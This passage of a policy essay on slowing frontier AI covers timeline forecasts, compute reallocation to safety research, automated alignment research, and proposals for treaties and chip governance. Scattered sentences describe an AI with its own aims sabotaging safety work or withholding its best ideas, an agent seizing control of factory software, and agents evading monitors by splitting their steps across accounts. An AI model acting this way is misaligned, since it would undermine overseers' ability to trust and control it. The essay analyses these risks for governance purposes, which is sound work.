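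The estimate of two to three days also leaves out the main benefit Anthropic wanted, which was protection against theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without doing the research. If better security takes six weeks to install, the delay ensures that it is in place before the next model exists. This protection is valuable even if the delay doesn't change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

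### How long the window may be

In November the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its AI timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially. At roughly that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if it could have the best people in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the member with the earliest forecast for a superhuman researcher had given only even odds that one would arrive before 2029.

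An AI system that could replace a whole research staff would have to choose its own questions and pursue them for months. Its arrival is therefore a reasonable marker for the end of the period between useful tools and strong agents.

The forecasters relied most on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their methods gave these dates for a superhuman researcher:

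| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's benefit per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

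The earliest date moves back if the model also has to match an estimate of how little AI was speeding up research in May.

Other analysts dispute the starting point. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI. The argument uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

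Doubling both labour and computing power doubles the speed of progress, but doubling labour alone makes progress only 1.46 times as fast. Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more computing power as its researchers became more productive, so some of the acceleration that seems to come from AI came from extra chips.

The forecast also depends on how well AI can judge research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) distinguishes predicting whether a small experiment's result will hold in a large one from knowing whether the measured result corresponds to anything of real value. Models can practise the first skill because the answer comes back fairly soon. The forecast date for AI that beats top experts is June 2027 if models improve at the second skill as fast as at the first, and February 2029 if they improve at it much more slowly.

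The window remaining after December 2026 could therefore last from a few months to about two years. The early dates are worth taking seriously, but they depend heavily on METR's uncertain estimate of one company's recent acceleration.

### What the time is worth

In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. More time helps only if safety work advances faster than capability work, and AI assistance alone does not guarantee that.

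Suppose a laboratory does 10 units of safety research and 100 units of capability research a month, and needs 1,200 more units of capability research to build a strong agent. It will finish in 12 months, having done 120 units of safety research. Now suppose AI triples the rate of both. The staff will see three times as much safety research each month, but the laboratory will build the agent in four months and will again have done 120 units of safety research, because the ratio of safety to capability research is still one to ten.

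| Case | Safety research per month | Capability research per month | Months until the agent | Safety research done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 10 | 100 | 12 | 120 |
| AI triples both | 30 | 300 | 4 | 120 |
| AI triples both, and capability research stops for one month | 30 | 300 | 5 | 150 |
| AI triples both, then a fifth of the AI labour on capabilities moves to safety | 70 | 260 | 4.6 | 323 |

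AI contributes 200 of the 300 units of capability research, so moving a fifth of that labour to safety research transfers 40 units a month. This nearly triples the safety research done in time, while a month's halt adds only a quarter. A three-day delay would add three units, or 2.5%. The transfer has a large effect because the laboratory was doing little safety research to begin with. It would have less effect if AI were worse at safety research than at capability research, or if the safety experiments lacked computing power.

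Preparations that take a fixed amount of calendar time are harder to finish in time in the second row. A new law that takes nine months would be ready in time without AI, but five months too late if AI triples the speed of research. Anyone relying on legislatures or new construction needs an actual delay, no matter how much safety research AI can do.

Computing power can be moved in the same way. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 4% for research with little effect on capabilities. In their alternative, these shares are 19% and 11%, and most of the freed computing power goes to customers.

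One can estimate the effect by borrowing an assumption from the economist Li Gan's model of the same choice. In its main scenario, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the speed of capability research rises with the square root of its computing power. Cutting capability research's share from 64% to 19% would then reduce its speed to √(19/64), or about 54%, of the original, and 12 months of progress would take 22. Over those 22 months, non-capability research would use about five times as much computing power as it would have in the original 12, because the period would be 1.8 times as long and its share 2.75 times as large.

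In Gan's model, going slowly also has a downside. Some danger comes from each gain in capability, however long it takes, but some builds up every month that a dangerous AI system is in use, and slower progress means more of those months.

In the main scenario, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, shifting extra computing power from customers to safety and spending much of it early reduces that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same shift reduces it to 14%. Capabilities still arrive on the same dates. Also allowing cuts to capability research reduces the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

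These percentages follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. The best source of the computing power also depends on the company. Gan cites one laboratory whose accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers. For such a company, slowing capability research would be the cheaper choice.

### Agents as safety researchers

Moving AI labour to safety assumes that AI can do safety research. Anthropic tested this by having Claude agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in an experiment it reported in April 2026. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels examples, and researchers try to train a stronger model on those imperfect labels so that it performs as well as if the labels had been correct. This is a small-scale version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

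The experiment measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the weak model's score, *S* is the strong model's score after training on the weak labels, and *C* is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose *W* is 60% and *C* is 80%. A method that recovers 23% of the gap between them brings the strong model to 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% brings it to 79.4%.

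Two human researchers recovered 23%, while the agents recovered 97% after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. However, the agents' methods transferred poorly to production-scale models. These results are strong evidence that AI can search for methods cheaply when software can score each attempt, but much weaker evidence that the methods it finds will be useful in production-scale models.

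The workers were agents that repeatedly tried an idea, read the result and tried another, so the experiment does not show that pure tools would have done as well. A developer who used only tools in order to lengthen the window would give up some of the labour that makes it valuable. But these agents were weak and worked on one problem with a score that people had chosen, so a rule that banned only strong agency could have allowed them.

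### Which safety work can people check?

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the second, it helps people make systems safe, measure how dangerous they are and hold back development where necessary. Carlsmith hopes for a period when AI can contribute a great deal to the second loop but cannot yet take control from people. How much the second loop achieves in that period depends on how much labour people put into it and how fast they let the first loop run.

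It also depends on whether people can trust the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes empirical research, which people can evaluate in much the same way as other experimental science, from conceptual research, where even experts often disagree about what counts as a good answer. Applied to some typical tasks, the distinction works out roughly like this:

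| Task | How people could check the result |
|---|---|
| Improve a measured score, as in Anthropic's experiment | Repeat the experiment on new data |
| Find requests that make a model misbehave | Send the requests to the model |
| Explain how a model reaches its answers | Predict what happens when its internal activity changes, which tests part of the explanation |
| Decide whether a test would expose a model that hides its aims | Train a model to hide something and try the test, though a naturally deceptive model may differ |
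| Argue that a training method will stay safe for a much more capable system | No direct check before that system exists |

On tasks that are hard to check, a model that is trying to help may produce a convincing but mistaken argument because people trained it on their own mistaken judgements. A model with aims of its own may also sabotage the work or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith is more optimistic about empirical research and thinks it could also help with conceptual research, for instance through experiments on how well people and AI systems evaluate arguments.

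The difference between the two kinds of research affects the calculation about the window. Suppose half of the laboratory's safety work has to stay at human speed because nobody can check an AI's version, and the project needs both halves. Tripling the speed of the other half makes the whole only 1.5 times as fast. If capability research still triples in speed, the agent arrives in four months. By then the laboratory has done 60 units of safety research, half the 120 it would have done without AI, even though the AI appeared to help both kinds of research equally.

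Some parts of capability research are also hard to check, as ronbodkin's two skills illustrate, so the imbalance may be smaller. But mistakes in capability research usually show up as a worse product, whereas a mistaken safety argument may cause no visible trouble until safety depends on it.

Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's September view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Much of the disagreement is about how much safety work belongs in the lower rows of the table. In an extra year, AI could run experiments that would take people many years, but people could do only about a year of any work they have to do themselves.

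### The planning overhang

An opposing view holds that a longer window is harmful. While people wait, their tools keep producing plans, software, scientific results and designs for machines, and the economy builds some of those machines. When a strong agent arrives, it can use all of this accumulated material, known as the planning overhang. An agent that arrived earlier would have had to work out its own plans and acquire its own resources, which would have taken time and given people a chance to notice.

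Suppose that people use AI tools for two years to work out how to run a country's factories with almost no staff, and companies build half of those factories. An agent that gained control of the software after those two years would have a detailed plan and working factories, neither of which it would have had at the start.

There are good replies to this as far as plans are concerned. An agent able to run a country's industry could probably also do the planning quickly. If it could reproduce two years of the tools' planning in two months, the stored plans would give it a head start of at most two months, while the delay would have given people two years. Many plans also lose their value if defenders have access to the same tools. For example, a list of weaknesses in a bank's software is useless to an attacker once the bank has fixed them. Amodei similarly says that the same AI systems are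 likely to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI.

The objection is stronger for physical resources. An agent cannot build thousands of automated factories or robots in two months, however well it plans. The best response is to build such factories and robots so that people can shut them down and no single piece of software controls them all, but owners have little commercial reason to pay for this.

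Delaying training can create a related overhang. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) argues that if developers postpone training while research into better methods continues, the eventual model benefits from all the improvements at once. If computing costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 17% more from the same computing power. The jump from one model to the next is then larger, and people have had no chance to learn from models in between.

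For this reason, annawang would let training continue but delay the use of the finished model. Larsen and Dean would limit the computing power for all capability research, which would also slow the improvement of methods. Either design addresses the overhang objection better than delaying the start of one training run.

### What could happen in a few months

A company can take some steps within weeks. Anthropic needs no outside permission for its waiting period. It has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with nearly the same access as employees and can judge whether its safety practices work as described.

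The fixed testing period that annawang proposes would also need an auditor. Before using a new version of a model internally, the developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. For a set number of days after filing, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model already causing damage.

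Larsen and Dean's disclosures would take longer to set up. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each one by whether it contributes to capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would then check them. Classification is the weak point, because research on controlling a model can also make it more useful. On the proposal's website, which has the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

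Such a system would be useful even if it didn't slow anything at first. Competitors could see whether a company was holding back as it claimed, and legislators could base a law on a process that companies had already tested. Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies use new models to build their successors. Passing a law and setting up an agency to enforce it could easily take longer than the shortest forecasts allow, so a voluntary version may have to come first.

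In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories point out that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The usual objection to a delay is that China would catch up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow down for a few months and keep its main advantage, which is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That argument depends on export controls remaining effective.

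Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They do not expect the year to be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining this kind of limit with rules that keep the newest models out of AI research, because the limit slows research immediately and the rules have more effect in the long run. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

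## Proposals to stop at the tool stage

A company can delay a training run on its own, but keeping every developer at the tool stage for years would take laws and probably a treaty. Tallinn doubted in 2011 that teams with narrow AI could hold back AGI, and two detailed proposals from 2025 rely on governments instead. Both exploit advanced AI's need for thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. They measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

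### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the worst danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would let people keep systems that lack one of the three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a capable oracle is general and intelligent but passive. The rules get stricter as the properties add up:

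| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
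| 4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. They would stay in force until an international agreement lifted them. A developer could still build a tier 3 system, but only with safety guarantees that nobody can currently give.

Regulation takes years, so Aguirre would start with liability. The makers of a system strong in all three properties would pay for any harm it caused, even if they were not at fault, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. Ordinary liability would apply to systems that are weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable, and to those at or below a tenth of the caps.

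The rule for counting training compute matters for successors because it would prevent developers from using distillation to get around the cap. When a student model is trained on a teacher model's output, the rule adds the teacher's training compute to the student's. If the teacher took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student takes another 2 × 10²⁶, the student counts as 1.1 × 10²⁷ and exceeds the cap.

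Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. A cluster of about 1,000 or more Nvidia H100 chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within a millisecond is at most 150 km away.

### The draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was called the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it. Their treaty would stop general AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, but would let people keep using existing models.

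| Rule | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Banned training runs | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | Counts towards the same cap | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Smaller runs under supervision | Registration above 10²⁵ FLOP | Approval above 10²² FLOP |
| Chips under control | Clusters of about 1,000 H100s | Clusters larger than 16 H100s |
| Banned research | A few kinds, such as self-replicating systems | Anything that makes general AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and better AI chips |

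The treaty's cap is one-thousandth of Aguirre's and below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous system.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to attend any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and approve it in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Only countries that joined could buy AI chips. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

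The exceptions are fairly broad. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Treaty members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 100 hidden chips would need about four months. A training run of that size would break the treaty, but the resulting model would fall far short of the best current ones unless training methods had improved a great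 deal.

Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model have to exchange data much faster than chips that only run one, so connecting chips with slow cables would largely prevent training but still allow them to run models. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of an operator's declared jobs to check the records. If 1% of the records were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false record about 95% of the time. But sampling cannot reveal work on undeclared chips.

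Research is the hardest of the three to check. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability about threefold a year. If that continued, in 4.2 years a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would match what 10²⁴ FLOP can do today. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. They propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and rewarding whistleblowers.

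These measures assume that people do the research. A country that knows where every leading researcher works learns much less about the research if agents in a data centre can run the experiments. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that if AI became able to automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR's estimate that AI has caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests this condition is now at least partly met.

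### One set of weights, two uses

Controls on running models are difficult because the same weights can serve as a tool or an agent. The chips may do almost identical work when 200 people each ask a model one question as when an agent uses it for a 200-step task. The loop that makes the model an agent can run on a laptop outside the data centre and send each step as a separate question, from several accounts if necessary.

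To find the agent, an inspector would have to read the requests, and would still face many false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day, 100 of which come from forbidden agents. A monitor that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 100,000 alarms a day, of which only one in a thousand would be correct. The monitor would also have to distinguish a strong agent from a permitted weak one, such as a program that spends ten hours fixing software.

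Aguirre's limit on running speed would not separate tools from agents either. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each word fragment it writes, or 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second at 100 fragments a second. A single system could therefore run five million copies of the model at that speed before reaching the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

Aguirre's definition of autonomy partly avoids the problem because it considers what a system could easily become. A model counts as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it carry out long tasks without supervision, and as passive only if it would stay passive after modest changes. In early 2025 Aguirre listed GPT-4 as an example of a model without strong autonomy. Most leading models today would not count as passive, because developers already sell them as agents. LawZero's predictor might not count either, since Bengio accepts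 that people could easily convert it into an agent. The exception for passive systems would therefore cover few models that are both general and very capable, so a rule meant to limit agency would in practice limit capability. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to keep such models from becoming autonomous, and suggests training them to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what to do.

Agency is easier to detect in training than in use. Under the draft treaty, developers would have to show all the code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP to inspectors, who could then see whether the run rewarded a model for completing long tasks. The list of approved methods could leave out this kind of training.

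Smaller runs would escape this check. Reinforcement learning takes roughly eight operations per parameter for each word fragment, two to write it and six to learn from it. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time, an attempt of 50,000 fragments takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so 10²² FLOP is enough for 625,000 attempts. That is about seven attempts at each of the 85,000 tasks on which DeepSeek trained V3.2. To stop weak agents from becoming stronger, governments would probably need a lower threshold for reinforcement learning than for other kinds of training.

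### What tools could do for a treaty

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes using AI to make agreements like this easier to reach and enforce. It argues that people can speed up the most useful applications by collecting training data for them or giving them computing power early. A group can do this without anyone else's consent, which is a large advantage over a pause. Getting a verification tool even a few months sooner could matter if it was then ready before the system it had to verify.

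Few of these applications exist in a form that a treaty could use:

| Use | How it would help | Nearest working example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data centres | Compare declared jobs with power use, network traffic and camera images | OpenAI's agents, which already monitor the company's own training runs |
| Inspection that reveals no secrets | Read confidential code and report only whether it breaks a rule | None for AI treaties |
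| Forecasting | Give rival governments a shared estimate of when a danger will arrive | Human forecasting groups, which still disagree by years |
| Negotiation | Search thousands of possible terms for a deal that every party prefers to no deal | None between governments |
| Software defence | Find and repair weaknesses before attackers can steal model weights | Anthropic's Project Glasswing |

The second of these would remove a serious obstacle, because neither the United States nor China wants the other's inspectors to read its code. An AI inspector could run on a sealed computer that both sides had examined, give a yes or no answer, and then be erased. Each side would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector or trained it to miss certain violations. In Forethought's conversation *AI for civilizational sanity*, two researchers also ask whether tools for coordination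 would lead to healthy cooperation or to collusion.

Software defence has the best evidence. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. People then struggled to repair them fast enough. A working defence therefore needs more than a tool that finds faults, and an agent that also wrote and tested repairs would remove much of the delay. Defending software against agents would thus create the same pressure to use agents that exists in research.

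None of the other uses in the table requires strong agency. A person could start each inspection or forecast and read the result. So in principle, a country could enforce a ban on strong agents without building one.

### What abstaining would cost

At RAND, an American research organisation, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compared two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace them, and agents can multiply. Output *Y* depends on capital *K*, technology *A* and the number of human workers *L*. In Tool World,

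*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

and in Agent World,

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))^0.65

where *N* is the number of agents and *ω*, between 1 and 10, is the number of workers each one replaces. If agents did as much work as the whole human workforce, output would rise by 57% before anyone added capital. AI also speeds up the growth of *A*. In Tool World it makes each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive, while in Agent World every agent that does research counts as at least one more researcher.

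Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Tool World grew by an average of 2.0% a year, barely faster than the 1.8% expected without AI, while Agent World grew by 5.8%. By 2045 Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large. The number of agents that a given amount of computing power could run had the most influence.

The average is misleading because a few runs with explosive growth pull it up. Agent World's median growth rate was 4.6%. After 20 years, an economy growing at that rate would be about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2.0%. Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs.

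The assumptions also favour agents. Sytsma assumes that the safety problem is solved and that mass replacement of workers causes no disruption, because the aim was to find an upper limit on the benefits. Tool World also gains very little from its tools. An AI system that could name the best experiment or design a new drug might make a researcher far more than 1.9 times as productive without acting on its own. The benefits lost by stopping at tools are probably well below the model's average.

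Even so, Sytsma found that safety would not have to be worth very much to justify Tool World. Depending on how much a planner dislikes risk, benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the output of 2025 would make up for the growth lost by 2045. For the least risk-averse planner in the study, Tool World's output would have to be 23% more valuable to equal Agent World's. That planner values output by its square root, so a chance of about 10% that Agent World loses everything would cancel its advantage (√(1/1.23) ≈ 0.90). Scher and colleagues also use 10% as an example of an unacceptable risk of extinction. The break-even calculation ignores growth after 2045, which would favour agents, and the value of the lives lost, which would favour tools much more strongly.

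Aguirre admits that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this a real drawback, but thinks researchers with good tools could find many of them anyway. Most people could still enjoy the benefits of AGI if it came later and safely. People who died in the meantime, including patients waiting for cures, would miss those benefits, and the only answer in this argument is that a catastrophe would kill them too.

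Sytsma's model also suggests that the temptation to cheat would be strong. In the median run, having agents that can multiply a year sooner was worth about 60% of a year's output. A government that believed this estimate would want much better evidence of compliance than its rivals' promises.

### Positions in December 2026

Anthropic said in June that it expected it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several companies in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, agree what would start and end the pause, and choose someone to settle disputes. Anthropic thinks training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and notes that earlier arms-control systems took decades to build. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about verification because large data centres are hard to hide,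 but seeing one reveals little about what its chips are computing. Anthropic's statement also concerns frontier development in general and would not commit the company to stopping at tools.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced the plan, which Britain will pursue as G20 president in 2027. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reports and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 29 November the leaders of AISI had told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

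The Compact would not keep AI at the tool stage, because an agent could plan and act for months and still comply as long as people could stop it. Britain wants international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so a slow negotiation could delay domestic rules too. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable.

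On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. Aguirre had proposed giving courts explicit power to order such a halt. A victory would stop some of the leading developers, but Moonshot and DeepSeek are not defendants.

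### Objections about enforcement and power

Many people think a ban would fail because someone would break it. Open-weight models strengthen this objection, since nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues accept that people would keep using the 50 to 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and would only prevent large changes to them. Every month without a treaty adds better models to that stock.

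They reply that training a much more capable system would still take thousands of chips, and that governments have enforced rules on dangerous technology before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. By the standard of Scher and colleagues, even one such failure with superintelligence would be unacceptable. A ban that most countries obeyed for ten years would still be very useful to anyone who mainly wants more time.

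Others fear that a ban would concentrate power. Two governments would decide who could train AI, their inspectors would be based in data centres, and officials would track researchers' jobs. The draft also lists remote switches that could turn off another country's chips. Forethought worries similarly about its own proposals, since tools for monitoring and negotiation could help a small group take and keep power.

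Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They would limit officials' authority to narrow purposes and require them to be open about how they use it. Aguirre would collect data only on the amount of computing, with no access to the models, and could require several independent governors to agree before a chip ran.

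That last safeguard would be effective against abuse by one government, but it conflicts with the checks required to enforce a limit on agency. A governor cannot determine from a count of operations whether a model is answering questions or pursuing a goal. To find out, inspectors would have to see what people ask their models to do, which is the information an abusive government would most want.
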